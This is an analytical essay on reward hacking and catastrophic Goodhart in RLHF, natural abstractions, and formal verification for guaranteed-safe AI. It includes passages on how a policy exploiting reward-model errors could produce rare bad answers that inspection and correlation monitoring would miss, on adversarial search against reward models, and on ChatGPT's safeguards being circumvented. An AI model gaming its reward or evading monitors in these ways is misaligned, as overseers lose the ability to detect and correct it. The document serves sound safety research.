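4. Derive a prediction that the theory could get wrong, and test it. (This is where a null baseline belongs, and it is close to what the 2016 reviewers wanted when they asked MIRI for examples.)
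5. State the range tested: which models, what inputs, how much training.

The order matters because measurement is expensive. Dropping assumptions on paper often shows that only one or two are worth measuring.

### A theorem about errors in the reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, did much of this for a theorem of their own. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to earn high predicted scores. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers also penalize the language model for moving far from the original, in the hope that the reward model is reliable for answers like the original's. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

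D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the new one does. Training tries to maximize the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Let V be the true value of an answer and X the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is U = V + X. Whether the penalty stops the model from exploiting X depends on the tail of X's distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two people's combined wealth is enormous, one of them is probably very rich. Human height is light-tailed, so if two people's combined height is unusually large, both are probably tall.

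Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any positive ε there is a policy with average proxy reward above M and divergence below ε. They also proved that if V is light-tailed, its average approaches the original model's as the divergence shrinks to zero. So when both conditions hold, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty and be only about as useful as before, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

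Some numbers show why the tail makes such a difference. Suppose a new policy gives the original model's usual answers 99.99% of the time, and the rest of the time gives answers that score above one million. This adds at least 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 to the average. Let p = 0.0001, and let q be the probability that the original model gives such an answer. If the policy changes nothing else, the divergence is

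p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x², so q is 10⁻¹². The first term is then 0.0001 × ln(10⁸) ≈ 0.0018 and the second is about −0.0001, for a total of about 0.002 nats. (The gain is nearer 200, because the average score beyond a million is two million.) For an exponential tail, the probability is e^(−x), so q is e^(−1,000,000) and the total is about 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 nats.

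The gap widens when the policy aims for rarer and higher scores. If it uses answers that score above one billion, it needs them only once in ten million times to raise its average score by 100. The KL divergence this requires drops to about 0.0000024 nats under the Pareto tail but stays at about 100 nats under the exponential tail. The smallest divergence that achieves the same gain under an exponential tail is still about 95 nats, reached by tilting the whole distribution smoothly towards higher scores.

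The average true value, V, hardly changes in the Pareto case. If V is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0017 nats can shift its average by at most √(2 × 0.0017), or about 0.06 standard deviations. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier and plainer presentation of the result, points out that an observer might not be able to tell the policy from the original model by its behaviour alone. In this example, an inspector would have to read about 7,000 answers to have an even chance of seeing a bad one.

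El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by studying how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as someone optimizes the measure. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, too much optimization is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Two separate analyses have found that the tail matters, which is a good reason to measure it.

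### Dropping the assumptions

The catastrophe requires a heavy-tailed reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward.

Without the assumption that V has a light tail, a policy can still earn unlimited proxy reward, but the theorem no longer determines what happens to V. It could improve, or it could fall without limit.

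The catastrophe doesn't require X and V to be independent, but a second, more reassuring theorem in the same paper does. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V grows without bound as developers weaken the penalty. The formal statement of this theorem omits independence, although the section heading and the discussion include it, and the statement is false without it. For example, if X = −2V, then U = −V, and a model that maximizes U makes V as low as it can.

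The printed proof also seems to assume its conclusion in the last step. A shorter argument works when the tails fall faster than any exponential. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(X/β) × e^(V/β). If X and V are independent, the policy reweights V by e^(V/β), and the weight moves to ever higher values of V as β shrinks. So the theorem holds once independence is restored to the statement, but an auditor who copied the assumptions from the statement alone would have missed independence, the most important one.

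Independence cannot be replaced by the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let true quality, V, have a standard normal distribution, and let the reward model make normally distributed errors only on mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1. As the score needed to keep an answer rises, nearly all the answers kept are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting average of V as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers, but the counterexample works either way because the limit is finite.

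The assumption that rewards have a heavy tail is false of every language model. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many answers, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat the heavy tail as an idealization. They count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. In the example above, "large enough" means that some answers must score more than a million.

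Finally, the theorem proves that a bad policy exists, but training may never find it, as the paper acknowledges. Kwa and colleagues suggest that when developers maximize reward minus a fixed multiple of the divergence, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which might let V grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. A model that already has a large proxy reward can then gain more by making its rare bad answers more extreme, and can offset the added divergence by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

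### What the tails of two reward models looked like

The heavy tail is therefore the assumption most worth measuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. For Starling they also used the Hill estimator, which settles on a stable value if the tail follows a power law.

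Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text, for which the Hill estimator did not stabilize. An outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. The researchers gave more weight to the chatbot's text, which is reasonable because RLHF does not start from a model that writes random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include anything much rarer than one in 16,000, but the Pareto example depends on answers that the original model gives once in a trillion times. So the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, using a method developed to find inputs that defeat a chatbot's safety training. The method repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score.

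The paper's best text scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the chatbot. The chatbot would write this text with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 0.01 × (1340 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats, and would raise the average score by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. (The paper gives 0.02571, which doesn't match its formula.) That is a very small gain for so much divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could give only the best-scoring one in 630,000 of the chatbot's own answers.

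This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for Starling with this chatbot. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The search also measured the proxy reward U, since nobody can observe the error X directly. U is the right quantity for testing the catastrophe theorem, which is about the tail of U. But the reassuring theorem requires X to have a light tail and to be independent of V, and measurements of U alone can't establish either.

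### Predictions that held and one that failed

The same paper includes two experiments where the researchers deliberately made the error heavy-tailed. In one, they drew N pairs of V and X at random, kept the pair with the highest sum and recorded its V, for values of N up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, V kept rising as N grew. With most of the heavy-tailed distributions, V rose at first, peaked when N was around 100 to 1,000, and then fell. With the heaviest-tailed distributions, selection barely raised V.

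In the other experiment, they trained a language model with a billion parameters by a standard RLHF method. They treated a learned reward model's score as the true value and created the proxy reward by adding an artificial error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" a lot. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion, even though the penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. The researchers caution that different settings, such as a cap on large rewards, would have prevented this.

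Both experiments could have come out differently, so they test the theory. They also show that training can find a bad policy when one is available. But the researchers chose the errors, so neither experiment shows that real reward models have errors like these. The failure in the training run was much easier to see than the one in the theorem, where nearly every answer looks normal.

For ordinary reward models, the theory predicts that more optimization should keep improving performance on the true objective if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But Gao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that this performance eventually fell when they optimized hard against small reward models. To explain the discrepancy, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because text that exploits the reward model's errors may tend to be bad. They also mention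 that a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI reward models in the earlier study might have had heavy tails that open ones lack. Someone with access to both sets of models could test all three explanations.

This failed prediction helped the audit by replacing a vague doubt about whether the theorem applies with a short list of things to measure. But it also means that a light tail does not rule out reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward.

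*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, reaches the same conclusion with a simple argument that does not involve tails. If the original model is equally likely to produce two outputs, then under the best policy with a KL penalty, the ratio of their probabilities is e^((U₁ − U₂)/β), where U₁ and U₂ are their proxy rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the worse output 0.5 higher, that policy will produce it e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the better one. One pair ranked in the wrong order is enough for this to happen, and every learned reward model probably has many.

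The penalty is still useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training against an ordinary reward model went much better with a KL penalty than without one. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it would no longer overrate unfamiliar answers, and the policy trained without a penalty did better than the one trained with it. This fits the idea that errors on unfamiliar text are the real problem and that the penalty is a crude way of avoiding them.

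### Natural abstractions: the claims and the theorems

Kwa and colleagues had a precise theorem and checked whether its assumptions held in real models. In Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, by contrast, the claim about the world was clear enough to excite people, but it was hard to tell which parts of it the theorems covered.

An abstraction is a summary that throws away most of a system's detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. For instance, an engineer can treat a chip as a logic circuit and ignore its electrons. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that people, AI systems and many other kinds of mind learn roughly the same abstractions. If this is true, an advanced AI probably has internal concepts that people would recognise, and aligning it may be easier. In the best case, human values would be among those concepts.

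In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divided the hypothesis into nine claims, wrote out full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had sketched, and compared the theorems with the claims.

One of the theorems, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message that people whisper along a line. The amount of information that the variables carry about the first one never grows along the chain and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Information that survives far along the chain must therefore pass from one variable to the next almost without loss, which supports one of Wentworth's claims about how abstractions arise.

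Wentworth also claimed that very little information survives, so that distant parts of the world affect each other only through small summaries. He had described this claim as more or less proven, but the three critics disagreed. The theorem does not support it, because if every variable in the chain is an exact copy of the one before, all the information survives, however much there was.

The other theorem generalizes a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a small summary of a large and sparsely connected system captures everything relevant to its parameters, most of the system follows a mathematically convenient kind of distribution. The theorem assumes that a small summary exists, so it can't be evidence that small summaries exist. Wentworth had hoped to connect it to his definition of an abstraction, but he told the critics that his proof was wrong and that he now thought there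 was an 80% chance the result itself was false.

None of the theorems showed the main claim, that different minds learn the same abstractions. The critics thought people should judge that claim mostly by other evidence.

They also found three places where the mathematics and the intended meaning come apart:

- The theorems are about how much information one thing carries about another, and ignore how hard it is to extract. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and be useless to anyone without the key. Two minds could share an abstraction in this sense and still be unable to translate between their versions of it.
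- The definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position reveals which side the other is on. But physicists can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description only the centre of mass reveals the side. Information that was redundant no longer is.
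- The theorems hold in the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a turning gear is useful to someone a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy, and most abstractions that people care about are like the gear's speed.

Finally, the critics were troubled that nobody had run a major experiment after more than three years of work. Wentworth had developed the theory to make such experiments possible.

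### Wentworth's reply and the later theorems

Wentworth accepted most of this. He agreed that the theorems ignored how minds represent abstractions, that they needed finite versions, that several claims lacked support, and that he had been overexcited about the small summaries. But he did not accept the objection about variables. He argued that physical influence is local, which gives every observer a strong reason to divide the world into nearby patches, and that mixing distant patches is not a reasonable alternative. One of the critics replied that the centre of mass seemed a perfectly reasonable quantity to him. Physicists use it all the time, so the objection seems to stand, at least until someone can say what makes a set of variables reasonable.

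Wentworth defended his approach to experiments and rigour. He had run some simple checks on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and he ran experiments when he expected to learn from them. But he thought people easily misjudge what an experiment is measuring, and he was still unsure about the details that would determine what to measure. He also thought it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalisation, and he thought academic researchers do this to make their work easier to defend.

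This is a good argument against auditing a theory too early, because a careful measurement of a badly defined quantity can mislead people more than no measurement at all. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's announcement that the core theory was 80% nailed down. A theory that is too unfinished to test is also too unfinished to be much evidence about AI systems. Wentworth later acknowledged that the finite versions had been harder to find than he expected.

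Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a finite version in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own hidden variable. Alice wants to know when her variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, so that someone could in principle translate his concept into hers.

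Alice's variable must satisfy two conditions. Under the mediation condition, X₁ and X₂ are independent once she knows the hidden variable. Under the redundancy condition, she can work out the hidden variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. Someone can work it out from either of two well-separated regions, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

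The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable must carry everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, this includes Alice's variable, so Bob's variable determines hers. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must be a function of his in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for error. Suppose someone who knows only X₁, or only X₂, is uncertain about Alice's variable by up to r bits, and Bob's variable fails the mediation condition by m bits. Then someone who knows Bob's variable is uncertain about Alice's by at most m + 2r bits. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand,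 someone who sees one batch is uncertain about the other batch's majority by 0.058 bits on average. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This answers the complaint about infinite limits and much of the complaint about missing proofs, but not the other objections. Alice's concept may be a function of Bob's that nobody could compute in practice, as with the encrypted message. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and make identical predictions about them. The theorem's allowance for error does not cover differences in those predictions, and two language models trained on different data will disagree at least a little. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables of this kind do not always exist, and offer only intuitive reasons to expect a mind to learn them when they do.

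The paper that proves the newer theorem cites evidence that separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. This supports the original hypothesis, but the paper doesn't check either of the theorem's conditions in a trained network. Such a check is now possible because the theorem, unlike the earlier theory, specifies the two errors to measure. By this section's standard, the theorem is a promising candidate for an audit but doesn't yet count as evidence about trained models.

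### Where measurement runs out

The most serious difficulty for this view is that measurements go out of date. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in 2024, but they tested chatbot reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on short texts, so their result gives little reassurance about an agent trained on profit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives several reasons to expect heavier tails when the reward comes from the outside world. Agents in simulated environments have exploited faults in the physics to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. Investment returns are heavy-tailed. An agent trained to maximize its wealth could do very well on average from a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to enter an enormous balance.

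Optimization can also change what researchers measured. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, both under artificially heavy-tailed rewards and under attacks that manipulate the reward through the choice of tokens. It reports that the Rényi penalty reduced the tail's inflation and kept the proxy closer to the reference score. If exploiting a reward model can inflate its tail, then scores from a model that doesn't exploit it will make the tail look safer than it is.

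The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x). Because it squares the new probability, it heavily penalizes a policy that makes a very rare answer much more common. The earlier example, in which a policy gives answers that score above one million 0.01% of the time, works out as follows:

| Probability that the original model's score exceeds x | KL cost (nats) | Rényi cost, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
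| 1/x² (Pareto) | 0.0017 | 9.2 |
| e^(−√x) (heavy, but lighter than Pareto) | 0.099 | about 980 |
| e^(−x) (exponential) | 100 | about 1,000,000 |

The remedy also needs an assumption, because the framework of Zhang and colleagues covers only tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The tail in the middle row qualifies, with θ = 1/2, but a Pareto tail is too heavy. Anyone relying on the guarantee still has to find out which kind of tail the reward has.

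Some assumptions can't be measured outside a laboratory. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift from near 1 towards 0 or below as a warning. A second measure compares the growth of the two rewards, after a calibration that assumes they rise in step during the first tenth of training. Both measures need a true reward, and developers who had one for everything they cared about would train on it directly.

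Even with a true reward, this kind of monitoring could miss the policy that the theorem describes. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, a window of 1,000 answers will contain no bad ones about 90% of the time, and the correlation will look normal. No practical amount of monitoring would reliably catch a policy that misbehaves once in ten million answers.

Developers can sometimes avoid the measurement by changing the system. If they bound every reward between −1 and 1, they don't have to estimate its tail, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding rewards can also create a new error, because a stock-trading agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one if both receive the minimum reward. Nor does it help with the pairs of outputs in *GARDO*, because a reward model can misrank two answers on any scale.

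## The view that systems should be built so that the proofs apply

Bounding rewards is a small change to make a system fit a theorem. Some researchers want to build whole AI systems this way. They would start from what they can prove, then design or restrict the system until it meets the theorem's assumptions, much as an engineer who can only analyse simple beams might build a bridge out of them.

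Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the best-known version of this proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in an AI that could do serious harm, because testers may miss a failure that someone else finds later. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, though better materials presumably helped too.

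### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposed guarantee has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

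One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a rulebook of ranked rules, with a smaller core for a backup system. The world model covers the rest of the vehicle, other road users, the road, the weather, and what people want. Monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the backup system takes over if they don't.

A single rule with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the specification is that the car must never hit a stationary object in its path. According to the world model, the sensors detect every such object within 60 metres, the brakes respond within half a second, and they then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs at most

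0.5v + v²/12

metres to stop. This equals 60 when v is 24, or about 86 kilometres per hour. So if a simple program keeps the car below that speed and brakes as soon as the sensors detect something, the car meets the specification. The driving itself can be left to a neural network that nobody understands, because the simple program overrides it. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about their approach in general. The theorem no longer has to describe what training produced, because it covers everything the network might do.

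Specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a rule that a self-driving car must not hit people can be written in terms of positions and speeds. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

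Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once a system has met such a specification, it gains nothing by optimizing further, unlike a system trained to maximize an unbounded reward. But they warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

The paper ranks verifiers from 0, for no guarantee at all, to 10, for a proof short enough that people can read it. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. A proof too long for anyone to read can still qualify, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it. This means that an AI that nobody trusts could write the proof. (No algorithm can verify every possible program, but developers only have to verify their own, and they can write it with the proof in mind.)

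### A proof about the model and not the world

On ice, the car might slow by only 1.5 metres per second every second. At 24 metres per second it would need 204 metres to stop, so it would hit an object 60 metres away. The proof would still be correct, because it applies only to a car whose brakes work as described in the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this problem is general. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

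How much this matters depends on the task, as three of the examples from Dalrymple and colleagues show:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust | The new program does what the old one did, without certain kinds of security flaw | Which inputs the program may receive, and what an attacker can do |
| Drive a car | A ranked rulebook | The vehicle, the road, the weather and other road users |
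| Diagnose disease | Correct diagnoses and effective treatment | The human body, and outside causes of disease |

The world model for the translation task is a short list of conditions of the kind programmers already write. A world model for diagnosis would have to include much of human biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proposals that depend on modelling biology would require something like a thousand years of progress, given that scientists don't yet know what about 40% of human RNA does.

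Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. One of their replies is to include uncertainty in the world model, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, then the real system is safe for those n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is sound, but ε has to be tiny. To be 99% confident about a year of driving with one step per second, a developer would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. Showing this by observation, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years of driving in which the model was never wrong. A thousand cars could do it in under four months, but only if future conditions resemble past ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues distrust testing because it relies on that same assumption.

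Nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, so they would let the world model contain a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. Choosing the set is difficult. If a pedestrian might step out five metres in front of the car, the formula above limits the car to about 19 kilometres per hour, and if a pedestrian might step out at any distance, the car can't move at all. A developer who wants a usable car has to rule out some behaviours, and those exclusions are again assumptions about the world.

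Another reply is that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. An opponent could reasonably doubt that this follows, because an AI needs a model good enough for the plan it has chosen, while a verifier needs one that covers every way the system could do harm. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

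Proponents' last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage, since people can only audit assumptions that someone has written down. But writing assumptions down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of the proposal has been Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should only act through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme would develop modelling and proof tools, fund an organization to train AI systems to use them, and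 apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million meant for training AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. As a result, he now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply most of the skills he had planned to pay for. ARIA also called off a second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish.

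Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the £18 million went to the tools and that the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. She also writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. This fits another objection from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that systems restricted to what people can verify could not compete with generally capable AI. The critic welcomed verified software but did not think it could replace other work on AI safety.

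ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Neither ARIA nor Ammann gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change. Still, the programme, which is due to end in 2027, has moved to problems where the world model mostly has to describe a computer, and Dickson's objection is weakest there. Success on these problems would be good evidence that AI can make proofs about software easy to produce, but much weaker evidence that anyone can verify an AI that treats patients or runs a power grid.

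### Bugs in verified software

Part of the existing record of verified software is encouraging. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which security testers repeatedly attacked real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood the attacks.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a machine fails. All three systems had machine-checked proofs about their actual implementations. The study found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which crashed servers, returned wrong results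 to clients or invalidated the guarantees.

They traced the bugs to false assumptions that the verified parts relied on. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes on the paper, describes where such assumptions enter:

- The interface with unverified code. A verified program still needs an operating system to send its messages and store its data, and a thin layer of ordinary code to connect the two. If the proof assumes that every message arrives whole, and the connecting code cuts off long ones, the program may do something that the proof appeared to rule out.
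- The specification, which may promise too little or too much. For instance, a server that charges a customer twice for one request can satisfy a specification that never says a request should take effect only once.
- The verification tools, and how people use them. A script that ignores an error from the proof checker could report success when the proof has failed.

A University of Washington lecture lists what Verdi's users have to trust without proof: the connecting layer, the Coq proof assistant, the OCaml programming language and the operating system.

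The sixteen bugs do not show that verification failed, because the study can't establish how many bugs the same systems would have had without proofs. According to the lecture, etcd, a similar program without a proof, has had bugs of the kind that Verdi's proof rules out. The study does show that once the inside of a program has a proof, the remaining bugs are concentrated at its interfaces. Testers should therefore focus there, for example by sending random or malformed data across each interface. ARIA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since its 2026 funding call invited teams to attack the verified software as well as teams to build it.

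An AI system has a much larger interface with the outside world than a database does. A database exchanges messages and files with a computer whose behaviour is mostly documented. An AI agent that can browse the web and write to people interacts with nearly everything, and nobody has a specification of how all of that behaves.

The proofs also take a lot of work. According to the lecture, one verified implementation has about 1,000 lines of code, but needed 30,000 lines to prove its main safety property and another 5,000 to prove that clients see consistent results. Ammann acknowledges that this effort has scaled badly with system size, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce it.

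### Proofs about trained weights

A limiter around a neural network removes the need to prove anything about the network. That works for a car's speed, but for many tasks no simple outer rule would be enough, and someone would have to prove something about the trained weights.

The simplest such proof is to run the network on every possible input, which is infeasible for anything large. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get shorter proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

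They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all and compare the results with the shorter proofs.

A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each input contributes to the output. The networks used a simple method, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one and copying whatever they attended to. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets a little over half of the attention, and for most other inputs the largest number dominates.

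This knowledge shortens the proof. Attending to a mixture of smaller numbers can't mislead the network more than attending to the worst of them would. So if it gives the right answer on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs with four. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary, instead of its fourth power. Still shorter proofs don't check even those cases, and replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Whatever the approximation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst about it. The averages over all 151 networks were:

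| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| A shorter proof with a cruder approximation | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantee in the last row is vacuous, because guessing at random would be right 1.6% of the time. A guarantee is often weaker than it needs to be because the proof assumes the worst about two parts of a network separately, and so may combine two worst cases that no single input could cause. The refinement that raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% addresses this by moving most of what the two parts share into one of them, so that the proof counts it only once.

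These statements are much stronger than the compression bounds for language models, because they concern particular weights and assume nothing about how the training data was sampled. The task, finding the largest of four numbers, also has a perfect specification, because the correct answer is never in dispute.

The method will be hard to extend to large networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the cube of the vocabulary size is 125 trillion, nearly as much as the total computation needed to run every input in the small case. Gross and colleagues were more worried about errors building up. When they approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the proof had to assume the errors combined in the worst way, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. If each of 30 components could double an error, for example, a worst-case proof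 would have to allow for growth by a factor of a billion, even if in practice the errors mostly cancelled. There may be no short explanation of why they cancel, in which case there may be no short proof either. The researchers suggest that future work might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

Later work has extended the method to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores avoiding this with a crosscoder, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable features at a time, but the paper does not give a formal proof.

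Other researchers have proved narrower things about more realistic networks. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, studied a trained transformer that also had only one layer, but included several standard components that the earlier networks lacked. They say that a text "overwhelms" a model if the output stays the same whatever anyone adds after it, up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens, which is too many to try. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on how much the added tokens can influence the output, and its running time grows only with the cube of their number. When it succeeds, it proves that the output can't change. This could help show that a user can't override a model's instructions, but it doesn't show that the output is good.

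In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about a transformer's attention, such as whether the same tokens stay the most important ones when the input changes slightly. Their guarantees are local, covering a limited range of changes around one input, while those of Gross and colleagues cover every input to the task. None of these results comes close to guaranteeing what a commercial chatbot will do. Faster computers may not be enough to make such a guarantee possible, because the obstacles include the way errors accumulate.

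### What a verified system still depends on

This approach removes one gap in the earlier theorems. Kwa and colleagues proved that a bad policy exists, but they still had to ask whether training would find it. A verifier that checks the actual program or weights avoids that question, although Murray and Fonseca's team found that rounding errors, compilers and connecting code still matter.

Even for the easiest task in the table, a specification can differ from what people intended. Suppose a company asks an AI to translate an old billing program from C to Rust and to prove that the two programs behave identically. If the old program sometimes charges customers twice, a valid proof guarantees that the new one does too. Ammann expects this kind of problem to matter more as proofs become easier to produce, because trust in a system will then depend mainly on its specification and the assumptions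 around it. Part of ARIA's programme therefore covers how to help people write and audit specifications, and who should decide which risks are acceptable.

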